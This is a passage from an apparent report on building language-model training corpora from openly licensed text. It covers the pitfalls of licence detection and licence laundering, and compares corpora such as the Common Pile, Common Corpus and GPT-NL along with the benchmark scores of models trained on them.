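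An earlier project had much worse results. Barbaresi and Würzner (2014), in *For a fistful of blogs*, collected 160,000 German-language WordPress blogs and looked for links to Creative Commons websites. According to Habernal and colleagues, this method was 65 per cent accurate on about 2,500 blogs. The two tests used different kinds of pages, so they don't show that C4Corpus had a better search pattern.

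### Why a licence link misleads

A local newspaper might illustrate a story with a CC BY photograph and, as the licence requires, add a credit and a link to the licence under the picture. A program that searches for licence links will then wrongly flag the whole story as CC BY, although the newspaper has licensed none of its own words. The program would not flag the story if the newspaper had left out the credit and link.

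Habernal and colleagues describe similar problems on blogs, where one page may have many photographs under different licences, or the home page may list articles under different licences. Van Oort and colleagues found that a footer can also mislead, for example when it gives a CC BY licence for the icons used on the site.

Kandpal and colleagues point out that searching for the words "CC BY" also misses the many sites that show the licence only as an image. Some owners write their own terms, such as "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", and others contradict themselves with "All rights reserved / CC-BY". A person may be able to guess what the owner meant, but a program can only accept or reject the page. Kandpal and colleagues found no reliable automatic method and often had to read the pages themselves.

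Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) left licence-filtered web archives out of *Common Corpus* for the time being because of these errors. They write that every project that had tried to find Creative Commons pages in such archives had struggled to identify the licences. They hope to combine a selection of trusted websites with a language model that reads the licence notices.

### The Common Pile's check of 1,000 websites

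For the web part of the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues adapted the C4Corpus pattern and applied it to 52 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, about half of those available. They kept only pages with a CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 marker. They then ranked the websites by amount of text and checked the top 1,000 by hand. A site passed only if its Creative Commons licence covered all the text, not just embedded pictures or some of the articles. The 537 sites that passed supplied about 51 million pages before further cleaning.

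The 46 per cent rejection rate is the most useful measurement of licence errors on the web because it comes from a real corpus rather than a small test. However, it is the share of websites rejected, and the share of mislabelled pages could be higher or lower. For example, a rejected magazine may have published some articles under CC BY, and the check removed those too.

Checking licences by website works best where one owner controls everything on the site. It works badly for blog hosts such as Blogspot, where bloggers choose their own terms. Blogspot was the second-largest source of English pages in C4Corpus, with about 503,000. Unless a corpus builder treats each blog as a separate site, a single decision about Blogspot will be wrong for many of its blogs.

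Hand-checking also leaves out small sites, however clear their licences are, because one decision about a large publisher covers much more text. The historian's canal article has a valid CC BY-SA licence, which the Common Pile accepts, but a personal website with a few pages would never be among the 1,000 largest.

### How C5 records the position of a licence

Bram Vanroy, a researcher at the Dutch Language Institute and KU Leuven, built the Common Crawl Creative Commons Corpus (C5) by reconstructing each page's structure and recording where each licence appears, instead of searching the page's code as one long string. He had funding from TNO, which uses part of the corpus for GPT-NL.

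Vanroy, in *CommonCrawl CreativeCommons*, lists four places in which the software looks. In order of preference, they are:

1. a metadata tag, which describes the page to software;
2. a block of structured data of the kind that search engines read;
3. a link element that the browser does not display;
4. an ordinary link that a reader can click.

If a page has several licences, C5 chooses the one in the most trusted place, then prefers one in the page's head, which holds information for the browser, and then one in the footer. This order makes sense because a licence in the metadata probably applies to the page, while a link in the middle of an article may apply to a photograph or be part of a discussion of copyright. C5 also keeps all the other licences it found and marks pages where they differ.

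Users can therefore decide how much evidence they need. Vanroy recommends discarding pages with conflicting licences and warns that errors may remain even after filtering by the licence's position on the page. The conflict check ignores version numbers, so a page that links to both CC BY-ND 3.0 and CC BY-ND 4.0 counts as consistent, although only 4.0 allows private adaptations. The suggested filter removes NC pages but not ND ones.

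### GPT-NL's three filters

Van Oort and colleagues wanted no false positives at all among the web pages in GPT-NL's corpus. They filtered C5 in three steps:

1. They grouped the pages by website and removed those without CC BY, CC0 or the Public Domain Mark.
2. They kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, where it usually applies to the whole website.
3. They ranked the remaining websites by size, checked by hand those with more than 250,000 words, and kept only the ones whose licence they could confirm.

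The position filter alone would have accepted the site with CC BY icons, because its notice is in the footer. A person who reads the notice can see the mistake immediately.

The three steps left 37 million words, or about 0.04 billion tokens, which is about 1.5 per cent of C5's 2.76 billion Dutch tokens. This percentage excludes the other languages in C5, which has 149 billion tokens in eight languages, because Van Oort and colleagues list only Dutch text from this source.

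The 98.5 per cent loss is not an error rate for the licences, because C5 contains NC, ND and SA pages, which GPT-NL rejects however well documented they are. C5 also contains duplicates, and the third step discarded every small website. The mix of licences probably explains most of the loss. Habernal and colleagues counted the pages under each licence in C4Corpus, which gives an idea of that mix.

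| Licence found on the page | Share of English pages | Share of Dutch pages |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| CC BY | 20.9% | 1.3% |
| CC BY-SA | 40.1% | 91.3% |
| CC BY-ND | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| The three NC licences | 34.5% | 6.8% |
| Undetermined | 1.5% | 0.2% |

These are shares of 7.7 million English and 238,000 Dutch pages from 2015, and they include any errors the pattern search made. Only about 1 in 75 of the Dutch pages had a licence that GPT-NL accepts, close to the 1.5 per cent that survived its filters. Excluding ShareAlike text therefore removes far more web text from a Dutch corpus than any check on label quality. GPT-NL's licence rule would admit about 21 per cent of the English pages, and the Common Pile's about 61 per cent.

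### Licences that authors and journals supply

Scientific papers have better licence records than web pages. Authors choose a licence from a list when they upload a paper to arXiv. One option is arXiv's own licence, which lets arXiv distribute the paper but does not let readers republish it. arXiv stores the choice with the paper, so a developer doesn't have to guess what a licence link in a footer refers to.

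Kandpal and colleagues collected 321,336 full texts of arXiv papers under CC BY, CC BY-SA and CC0, compared with 2,538,935 abstracts, so about one paper in eight had a licence they could use. The true share may be slightly higher if some papers failed to convert from their source files.

Dataset builders could take every arXiv abstract because arXiv treats abstracts as metadata, which it releases under CC0. arXiv opened in 1991, but Creative Commons did not publish CC0 until 2009, so authors could not have chosen it for papers uploaded before then. For the abstracts of those papers, the waiver depends on arXiv's policy and on the authors having accepted it in some form. A dispute seems unlikely, since authors want people to read their abstracts.

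For PubMed Central, Kandpal and colleagues used metadata showing that the journal had placed an article under CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0, and collected about 4.1 million documents. This metadata is good evidence because the journal normally has the author's agreement and knows which licence the author selected.

### Crossref, Unpaywall and OpenAlex

Most papers are in neither archive, so developers use databases that cover all publishers. The three most important ones each present licences differently.

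Crossref is a nonprofit that registers permanent identifiers, called DOIs, for publishers' articles. A publisher can add licences to an article's record, each with a start date and the version of the article it covers. One record may contain a Creative Commons licence for the published article and separate terms for text mining, so a program that reads only the first entry may pick the wrong terms. Publishers don't have to list licences, so an article may have one that its record doesn't show.

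Unpaywall is a database of free copies of papers. For each article, it lists the copies it has found on publishers' sites and in repositories, with the version of each and any licence it could identify. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scientific work, also records licences for separate copies of the same paper.

Langlais and colleagues built the scientific part of Common Corpus mainly from OpenAlex. They selected records labelled CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC0 or public domain, then followed the links to the papers, which were usually PDFs. They say OpenAlex made the collection possible, because a lack of licence information had held back earlier projects.

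Kandpal and colleagues rejected OpenAlex as a source because they were not confident that its licence information came from copyright holders. They say this information is known to be inaccurate, citing a 2023 analysis by Jahn, Haupka and Hobert. That analysis concerned open access information, which is mainly about whether people can read a paper for free. Errors there are a reason to suspect the licence information, but they do not show how often it is wrong, and Kandpal and colleagues give no error rate for it.

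The Common Pile also depends on a similar database. Its largest group of papers comes from peS2o, a collection prepared for training by the Allen Institute for AI. Kandpal and colleagues selected the openly licensed ones using metadata from Semantic Scholar, the institute's search engine for scientific papers. Their objection to OpenAlex applies to Semantic Scholar as well, because it too collects information about other people's papers. The two corpora therefore differ less than they first appear to.

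Of the 6.3 million papers that passed this filter, 97.3 per cent were under CC BY, 1.9 per cent under CC BY-SA and 0.6 per cent under CC0, and 0.2 per cent were in the public domain. ShareAlike is therefore much less important in science than on the web, and a developer who refuses only CC BY-SA loses just 1.9 per cent of these papers.

These percentages leave out every paper without an open licence. Piwowar, Priem and colleagues estimated in *The State of OA* (2018) that at least 28 per cent of all scholarly articles were free to read. The most common kind of free article was available on the publisher's website but had no identifiable licence. The share of free articles has grown since, but an open access label in a database may still mean only that anyone can read the paper.

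### Which copy of the paper does the licence cover?

A paper may exist as a preprint on arXiv, an accepted manuscript in a university repository and a final article on the journal's website. The copies can have different licences, and a developer needs to find the licence of the copy it downloads.

A chemist might upload a preprint under CC BY and then publish a revised version in a subscription journal. Anyone may keep using the preprint under CC BY, but that licence doesn't cover sentences the chemist added later. A developer that finds "CC BY" in a catalogue and then downloads the journal's PDF has applied the preprint's licence to the wrong file.

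The reverse can also happen, with the preprint under arXiv's own licence and the journal article under CC BY. A developer that looks only at arXiv will discard a paper it could have used. If the author had the right to license both versions, the text common to both is available under CC BY, but the developer should take it from the journal and record that source.

Removing duplicates can hide a licensing mistake. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90 per cent of their 20-word sequences, so a preprint and a lightly edited article may count as one. A corpus should keep the licence that belongs to the version whose text it keeps.

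A correctly identified licence may still not cover everything in the file. Authors often reprint a figure from another publisher with permission, but that permission doesn't allow them to put the figure under CC BY. Many journals' licence notices therefore exclude outside material marked with its own credit line. A plain-text corpus usually drops the figures, so the problem is smaller than it would be for a model trained on images. But a reprinted questionnaire, table or poem stays in the text, without the layout that set it apart.

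Kandpal and colleagues used a stronger method for books from the Directory of Open Access Books, an index of peer-reviewed titles. They downloaded English books that the directory listed as CC BY or CC BY-SA, then kept only those with a recognised licence statement in their opening or closing pages. An error in the directory therefore lets in a wrongly licensed book only if the book contains the same error. The check could also work for papers, since many PDFs have their licence on the first page, but it would exclude papers whose licence appears only on the journal's website.

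A developer should look inside a paper's file for its licence. For example, the copy of the study of German blogs in the repository of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences has a cover page that gives its licence as a German version of CC BY-NC-SA 3.0. A program that extracts only the article's body would miss that notice.

### When the wrong person applies the licence

Software can read a licence label correctly and still be wrong about the licence, because the person who applied it may not have had the right to do so. In *licence laundering*, someone redistributes a work under a licence that its owner never gave. For example, a fan might upload a television interview to YouTube and select CC BY, or copy song lyrics into a wiki whose pages are all under CC BY-SA.

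A false licence gives the developer no rights. In the United States, relying on one honestly is not a defence to infringement, although a court may reduce the damages. The developer may have a claim against whoever applied the false licence, but that is of little use if that person is anonymous.

Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering on YouTube rampant. They chose more than 2,000 channels that regularly publish their own original material under CC BY, rather than searching for videos with that licence. They transcribed the speech in over 1.1 million videos, more than 470,000 hours in total. Common Corpus uses YouTube Commons, a collection of transcripts of 2,063,066 videos that their uploaders marked CC BY. The two teams collected different videos, so the difference between their totals does not measure how many were mislabelled.

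Wikis need a similar check. The Common Pile includes archived copies of about 330,000 wikis that Wikimedia doesn't run, selected by the licence in each archive's description. Kandpal and colleagues then removed wikis that appeared to contain a lot of laundered text, such as collections of song lyrics or transcripts. This catches the obvious cases, but would miss a few pages of a recent book pasted into a gardening wiki.

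They also refused a dataset of posts from the technology discussion site Hacker News that was available on the data-sharing site Kaggle. In all these cases they judged the source as well as the label. They accept that laundering is very hard to detect completely and that some may remain in the Common Pile.

### Licences on collections

Collection licences, described earlier, can mislead developers even when nobody has lied, because a dataset's download page shows a licence on the compilation in the same place and format as it would show a licence on the contents.

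Like FineWeb and Dolma, the large web corpus TxT360 has an ODC-By licence of this kind. The same problem affects papers. The Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, from which peS2o derives, also has an ODC-By licence, which Langlais and colleagues explain covers the combined metadata for 81.1 million English articles and leaves the individual authors' copyright in place.

HPLT, a European project that turns web crawls into text, gives the clearest notice that a dataset's licence may not cover its contents. In its dataset terms, HPLT (2023) states, "We do not own any of the text", puts only the "packaging" under CC0, and explains how owners can request removal of their material. A program that sorts datasets by licence would still find CC0, the label corpus builders treat as safest, on a collection of ordinary copyrighted web pages.

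Gienapp and colleagues require an explicit licence for every document in the German Commons. They exclude datasets in which only the compilation or the metadata has an open licence, which rules out most datasets made from web crawls. The requirement also excludes text that may be openly licensed but has no record of its licence.

Code has the same difficulty at a smaller scale, because one software project can include files under several licences. When a detector found more than one licence in a project, Kandpal and colleagues kept the project only if all of them were open.

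### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

The best-known audit of dataset labels was done in 2023 by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who trace where AI training data comes from. For more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly those used to teach models particular tasks, they compared the licences shown on popular hosting sites with the licences they traced to the original sources. The sites showed no licence for more than 70 per cent of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did show were wrong.

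The audit covered datasets, so its error rates should not be applied to web pages or journal articles. Datasets are unusually easy to mislabel because people copy them, combine them with others and upload the result. Accepting any Hugging Face dataset tagged CC BY would still be unsafe, because the Initiative often found that sites showed a more permissive licence than the dataset's creators had chosen. A commercial developer relying on such a label could break the real licence.

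Kandpal and colleagues use the Initiative's records to choose the Common Pile's task datasets. They require an open licence confirmed by the audit, text not written by a model, and original sources recognised as being in the public domain. Their list has at least one contradiction, though. It gives the licence of AdversarialQA, a question-answering dataset, as CC BY-SA 3.0 in two entries and as the permissive MIT licence in a third, where the name is misspelled.

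The contradiction doesn't affect the Common Pile, which accepts both licences, but it would affect KL3M or GPT-NL, whose rules exclude ShareAlike text. A developer with a stricter rule therefore needs to check even a hand-audited list again before using it.

### Licences that change

Kandpal and colleagues collected the Common Pile in late 2024 and note that owners may since have changed their licences. Removing a Creative Commons notice does not end the permission already given, but a developer should be able to prove that the notice was there. Common Crawl helps because each snapshot preserves the page's code and the date of the visit.

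The 52 snapshots cover more than a decade, so the Common Pile may include a page from 2014 whose owner now reserves all rights. A developer who wants to respect owners' current wishes would have to check the page again, though the licence doesn't require this.

The licence version can also vary within a single site. Stack Exchange posts are under version 2.5, 3.0 or 4.0 of CC BY-SA, depending on when people wrote them. If a corpus records only "CC BY-SA", a developer can't tell from it, for example, whether they have 30 days to correct a breach.

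Websites can also change their terms of use without changing the licence on an article. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that website terms restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4, a widely used web corpus separate from C4Corpus. Kandpal and colleagues report that a site's terms often conflict with its instructions to crawlers.

### Text written by a model

Some datasets of model-written text have open licences, but it is unclear how much of the text those licences can cover. Kandpal and colleagues give the example of WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Copyright may not protect much of what a chatbot writes, so there may be little to license. But an answer may repeat a passage that the model memorised from a copyrighted book, and the dataset's publisher cannot license that passage.

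The Common Pile excludes model-written datasets, while GPT-NL accepts text that a model produced from a traceable source. Van Oort and colleagues reject text that a model wrote from a prompt alone, such as an encyclopaedia paragraph, because nobody can tell where its facts came from.

The distinction is reasonable, but it only reduces the risk, because a model that paraphrases a permitted sentence may still add wording from its training. Translation leaves less room for this than free rewriting.

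Neither rule catches every case. Common Corpus uses a program based on Meta's Llama 3 to correct errors in scanned books and newspapers. Langlais and colleagues say that it rarely changes correct words but can rewrite text on badly damaged pages. Some text in a public-domain collection may therefore come from a model trained on unlicensed data. The Common Pile's web pages include snapshots from 2023 and 2024, when people were already publishing chatbot text under their own names. Kandpal and colleagues describe filters for language, quality and duplicates, but none for machine-written pages.

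### Strict on licences, lenient on evidence

A developer's list of accepted licences doesn't show how the developer determines a text's licence. GPT-NL's list is shorter than the Common Pile's, but for papers and videos its developers rely on sources that the Common Pile's builders rejected as unreliable.

| Type of text | Common Pile's evidence | GPT-NL's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Licence marker, then a hand check of the 1,000 largest websites | Licence in the header or footer, then a hand check of websites with over 250,000 words |
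| Scientific papers | Author's choice on arXiv, journal's licence in PubMed Central, Semantic Scholar metadata | Mainly OpenAlex, through Common Corpus |
| YouTube transcripts | More than 2,000 channels chosen by hand | Uploaders' CC BY labels, through Common Corpus |

GPT-NL checks licences most carefully for its filtered web pages, but these supply only about 0.04 billion of its 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, or roughly 0.1 per cent. Translated YouTube transcripts supply 6.2 billion of the Dutch tokens, or 17 per cent, and OpenAlex papers supply 48 billion of its 207 billion English tokens, or 23 per cent.

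Van Oort and colleagues collect information about each of their other datasets, sometimes by talking to the people who made it, and read samples. They can reject a dataset after a risk analysis. Reading samples helps them find poor or harmful text, but a transcript doesn't show whether the person who uploaded the video had the right to license it. Most of their Dutch text comes from councils, courts, archives and other public bodies, whose documents are much less likely to have a false licence.

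They make a smaller error with the YouTube collection, listing it as public-domain transcripts although the videos were marked CC BY. This matters because a developer who publishes a CC BY transcript or a translation of it has to credit the creator.

Translation also makes licence laundering harder to discover. Van Oort and colleagues translated English and Spanish transcripts into Dutch, so a speaker who searches the published corpus for their own sentences will not find them. If the uploader had no right to apply CC BY, the translation is an unauthorised adaptation unless a copyright exception covers it. By then, the builders of two collections have accepted the original label.

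## What does filtering cost in text and model quality?

A developer who keeps only text with a confirmed licence is left with a small fraction of the text on the open web. The mixture is also unusual, with a lot of code, patents, official documents and old newspapers, and very little of what people write online about their daily lives. Models trained on this text have matched models of the same size trained on an equal amount of unlicensed text. But there is too little of it to train for as long as developers now do. None of the tests described below measures what is lost by excluding one particular licence.

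### How much text is left

Typical training corpora have between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). FineWeb, a corpus of English web pages filtered for quality but not by licence, had 15 trillion tokens when it came out in 2024. The openly licensed corpora are much smaller.

| Corpus | Tokens | Main languages | Prominent contents |
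|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | English | Web pages of every kind |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion | Many | Public-domain books, code, scientific papers |
| Common Pile, as collected | About 2 trillion | English | Code, patents |
| Common Pile, after cleaning | About 460 billion | English | Patents, scientific papers, code |
| KL3M | 1.35 trillion | English | Company filings, US government documents |
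| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 523 billion | English, Dutch | Code, old English texts |
| Open License Corpus | 228 billion | English | Legal and scientific text |
| German Commons | 155 billion | German | Historical newspapers, old books |

The token counts come from different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so small differences mean little. The count for the cleaned Common Pile is an estimate based on its file size, at four bytes per token.

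That cleaned figure is the fairest to compare with FineWeb, and it is about 3 per cent of FineWeb's size. Kandpal and colleagues kept only 0.26 terabytes of their 4.8 terabytes of code, mainly well-documented files in common programming languages. Filtering cut their unofficial wikis from 437 gigabytes to 14. Patents make up over a third of the 1.8 terabytes that remained.

The size of a source was also a poor guide to its value. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source separately and weighted the sources partly by the results. The model trained on patents did badly, so patents supplied only 4 per cent of the tokens in the final training mixture. The usable supply of open text is therefore smaller than even the cleaned total suggests. But it is growing. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

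### Blogs, news and smaller languages

Kandpal and colleagues report that personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports are poorly represented in the Common Pile. People who write about knitting or football seldom think to attach a licence, and the team's manual check doesn't cover the small sites that have one.

Recent news is even scarcer. The Common Pile's news collection comes from 20 outlets that publish under CC BY or CC BY-SA, including Global Voices, the Russian exile outlet Meduza and the Iranian agency Tasnim. After cleaning, it is 0.3 gigabytes, less than 0.02% of the corpus. A model with no other source of news would get an unrepresentative picture of world events.

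The German Commons has far more news, but its largest newspaper collection covers 1671 to 1994. Only one of its news collections, Wikinews, follows current events, and it holds about 10 million of the 73 billion news tokens that Gienapp and colleagues count. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus has little recent information about the world compared with FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb. Old text also reflects the attitudes of its time. Van Oort and colleagues found a lot of harmful content in the Dutch archives but included them for their historical value.

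The shortage is worst in smaller languages. Common Corpus has only about 8 billion Dutch tokens. The GPT-NL team raised the public supply to 36 billion, but 14 billion of those come from municipal council documents, so a model could learn more about local government than about everyday subjects such as cooking.

Some languages have too little training text even without licence filtering. OpenEuroLLM trains on web crawls without a licence filter, and it still needed another 100 billion words for every language except English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that it fills the gap with machine translations of English web text. In Slovenian or Danish, a licence filter removes most of a supply that was already too small.

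### A controlled test of eight corpora

Kandpal and colleagues compared the quality of corpora by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each for 28 billion tokens, with the same architecture and training settings. They compared the Common Pile with three corpora that aim to be openly licensed (KL3M, the Open License Corpus and Common Corpus) and three built without a licence filter: the Pile, an older mixture of 22 sources; OSCAR, which is lightly filtered web text; and FineWeb, which represents current practice. They trained an eighth model on the Common Pile without its task datasets, which resemble test questions.

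The tests are multiple choice. MMLU has exam questions on many subjects, and ARC and OpenBookQA (OBQA) have school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. CommonsenseQA (CSQA), PIQA and SIQA cover general, physical and social common sense. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training text | MMLU | ARC | OBQA | HellaSwag | PIQA | CSQA | SIQA | Mean |
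|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 20 | 33 | 29.0 |
| KL3M | 26.3 | 31.8 | 28.4 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 38.0 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 27.5 | 33.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 27.0 | 34.2 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 37.7 | 35.7 |
| Common Pile | 29.5 | 38.0 | 32.4 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Common Pile, no task datasets | 28.7 | 37.7 | 31.0 | 37.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 38.5 |
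| The Pile | 27.8 | 37.0 | 28.6 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| OSCAR | 27.6 | 35.4 | 30.4 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb | 29.1 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 42.4 |

The last column is the unweighted mean of the seven scores. The averages Kandpal and colleagues report are one to two points higher, but the corpora rank in the same order.

The Common Pile beat the other openly licensed corpora on every test. It had the best MMLU score and tied with FineWeb on ARC, but FineWeb scored higher on the other five tests, with its largest leads on HellaSwag (8.3 points) and PIQA (7.6). Both tests draw on the sort of knowledge found in blogs and how-to pages, so the result is consistent with the Common Pile's shortage of such text.

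The 0.4-point lead on MMLU means little, because even the best of these models scored less than five points above chance. Models this small score low because they have learned few of the facts that MMLU tests.

The comparison also favours the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues weighted its sources partly by how well models trained on each one did on the same tests, and they did not reweight the rival corpora in the same way. Some of the four-point lead over Common Corpus may come from that tuning. Common Corpus was also at a disadvantage because it is multilingual and the tests are in English.

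The test also does not measure how having less text affects model quality, because each model trained on 28 billion tokens and even the smallest of these corpora holds several times that.

### The Comma models

The amount of available text matters more in longer training runs. Kandpal and colleagues compared their two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T (one trillion tokens) and Comma v0.1-2T (two trillion), with models of the same size and training length trained on unlicensed text. They also included Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as an upper reference.

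The evaluation included eleven tests, two of them on programming. In HumanEval, one of the programming tests, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works.

| Model | Tokens read | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Mean of all 11 tests | Mean without the 2 coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
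| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Both Comma models have a higher overall mean than the Llama model of the same training length, but only because of the two coding tests. Without those tests, Llama 1 is ahead by one point and Llama 2 by one and a half (last column). Filtering by licence reduces quality least in programming, because open-source licences make good code easy to obtain legally. It reduces quality most on everyday scenes, where Llama 2 beat the longer-trained Comma model by about 12 points.

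Small score differences on a single test are unreliable. When Kandpal and colleagues repeated the trillion-token run with other settings, the score on the harder half of ARC ranged from 45.2 to 50.8, while the overall mean stayed between 53.5 and 53.8.

The supply of usable text began to run short in the two-trillion-token run. The team had planned its mixture for one trillion tokens, with up to six passes over the best sources, and used it twice, for up to twelve passes. A final stage on selected high-quality text, also doubled, added four more passes over sources such as the open textbooks of LibreTexts. Earlier research suggests that models gain less and less from repeated text, and Kandpal and colleagues think a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would have done better.

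Qwen3 was trained on 18 times as much text as the longer-trained Comma model, and its developers had newer methods, so its large lead doesn't show how much licence filtering lowers model quality. But the licence rule does limit how far anyone can close the gap. To reach Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens with the cleaned Common Pile alone, a developer would have to repeat it about 78 times.

### The effect of a single licence

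The choice and weighting of sources seem to affect model scores more than the licence rule does. KL3M refuses ShareAlike text, but the test doesn't show that this caused its low scores, because KL3M also leaves out most scientific papers under CC BY and company filings dominate it. Common Corpus, which accepts ShareAlike text, scored on average only 1.5 points above KL3M and 3.5 points below the Common Pile, which follows much the same licence rule as Common Corpus.

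The data mixture used to train the Comma models suggests that ShareAlike text is more useful for training than its volume implies. Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia wikis, both under CC BY-SA, make up 8 per cent of the cleaned Common Pile but supplied 22 per cent of the tokens in the main mixture and 30 per cent in the final stage. A developer who follows KL3M's or GPT-NL's rule has to replace that text with text Kandpal and colleagues rated lower. Measuring the loss would take two training runs of equal length on the Common Pile, one with its ShareAlike text and one without.

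Li came closest to isolating the effect of a licence rule, though only for the last stage of training. Li trained the model for medical trials twice with the same settings, once on all the articles and once on only the permissively licensed ones. The licence-filtered version was 1.2 points less accurate at reading trial results (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 2.1 points). Li's released version, which reads longer extracts, answered 92.7 per cent of the questions correctly, against 94.1 per cent for the private version.

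Some or all of that loss may come from having 46 per cent fewer articles. A third version trained on the same reduced number of articles, chosen at random, would have separated the effect of the licences from the effect of the smaller dataset.

### Open-text models in late 2026

Developers still train models on open text, but mostly with modest aims. Pleias has built models on Common Corpus, and Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that the company wants to show that a fully open model is viable even if it is less capable than proprietary ones. Pleias has a commercial interest in open data, which makes its admission that its models are weaker more credible. Drabczyk and Tarkowski conclude that web crawls are the only source large enough for sufficiently capable models.

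*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a narrower project, which trained language models from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish, deliberately limited to text from before 1918. The release includes the full text of 294,369 documents. For 93 per cent of those from the Internet Archive, the library that holds the original states that it is in the public domain. The corpus is far too small for a general assistant, but others can inspect everything the models learned from.

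To reduce the effect of filtering on quality, GPT-NL's developers, Van Oort and colleagues, want the model to interpret documents that a product retrieves, so it needs less knowledge of the world itself. For example, a civil servant could give it a new regulation and ask for a summary. Open text suits this use because it contains a lot of official prose, but the product needs permission or a copyright exception for the documents it retrieves.

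None of these models rivals the leading systems. The best-documented comparison is still between Comma and Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025.

### Opt-outs remove much less text

Some developers respect opt-outs instead of filtering by licence. Studies of how much text and model quality this loses are easy to misread as estimates for licence filtering. Most web pages have no licence and no opt-out, so they pass an opt-out filter but fail a licence filter.

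Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of filtering FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. They removed every page whose website blocked AI crawlers in its robots.txt file as of January 2025, which cut 8 per cent of the tokens. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5 and the one trained on the filtered corpus averaged 42.8. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6.

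Part of the explanation is that filtering did not remove all of the opted-out text, because other sites republish articles. Fan and colleagues still found New York Times passages in the filtered corpus. The result was different for medicine, which they tested by taking a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of opt-out-compliant text and training it a little further, with and without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9.

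The models were small, and both kinds were trained on the same number of tokens, so the study provides little evidence about a developer who needs every available page. It provides no evidence about licence filters. The licensed web pages in the cleaned Common Pile total about 15 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of FineWeb.

The word "permissive" needs the same care. *Apertus* (2025), on open models from a project whose leaders also worked on the opt-out study, describes filtering FineWeb and FineWeb-2 to remove sites that block AI crawlers, so that the data has "only permissive content". A page counts as permissive here if its owner hasn't objected, so the data can include ordinary copyrighted text. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a filter that scores each document for signs that it is copyrighted. The filter removed 18.8 per cent of the corpus at one threshold and 5.9 per cent when it required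 stronger evidence. Text can be copyrighted without a notice, so a filter that keeps more than 80 per cent of a general corpus removes the most obvious protected text but does not select licensed text.

Respecting opt-outs could remove more text and reduce model quality further as more sites use them. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million websites in October 2026 and found opt-outs on between 0.70 per cent (Germany) and 3.82 per cent (the Czech Republic). These are shares of sites, not of text, and large sites opt out more often. Platforms set many of the opt-outs by default, including 78 per cent of those on the Czech list, mainly through one provider of online shops. A single company can therefore change the figure for a whole country. Losing product pages would probably hurt a model less than losing text from medical publishers.

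### Paying for the missing text

Van Oort and colleagues filled part of the gap with roughly 25 billion Dutch tokens that the GPT-NL project licensed from news publishers and other partners. These tokens make up about two fifths of the model's Dutch training text and include the recent news that the public corpus lacks.

The project negotiated common terms with a group of data providers called the Content Board. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, each provider receives a share of the model's revenue based on how much text it contributed and how much of that text the project used. The publicly funded project therefore avoids a large upfront payment, but the providers' income depends on a model that has no paying customers yet. Van Oort and colleagues describe the data but do not report the model's test scores, so the gain in quality from the licensed text is unknown.

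Other European projects have made smaller deals. PLLUM, the Polish project, needed a dedicated team to negotiate with publishers, and licensed text was still only a small, though valuable, share of its corpus. In Slovenia, GAMS obtained the press agency's material in exchange for technical support. Its agreement with the National Library for digitised books still in copyright took two years to reach and was concluded in June 2026. OpenEuroLLM has no budget for licences.

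Buying text also means losing one of the main benefits of open data. The GPT-NL team will publish only metadata about the licensed collections, so outsiders cannot search them for passages the model repeats, and the next Dutch project will have to negotiate for the text again.
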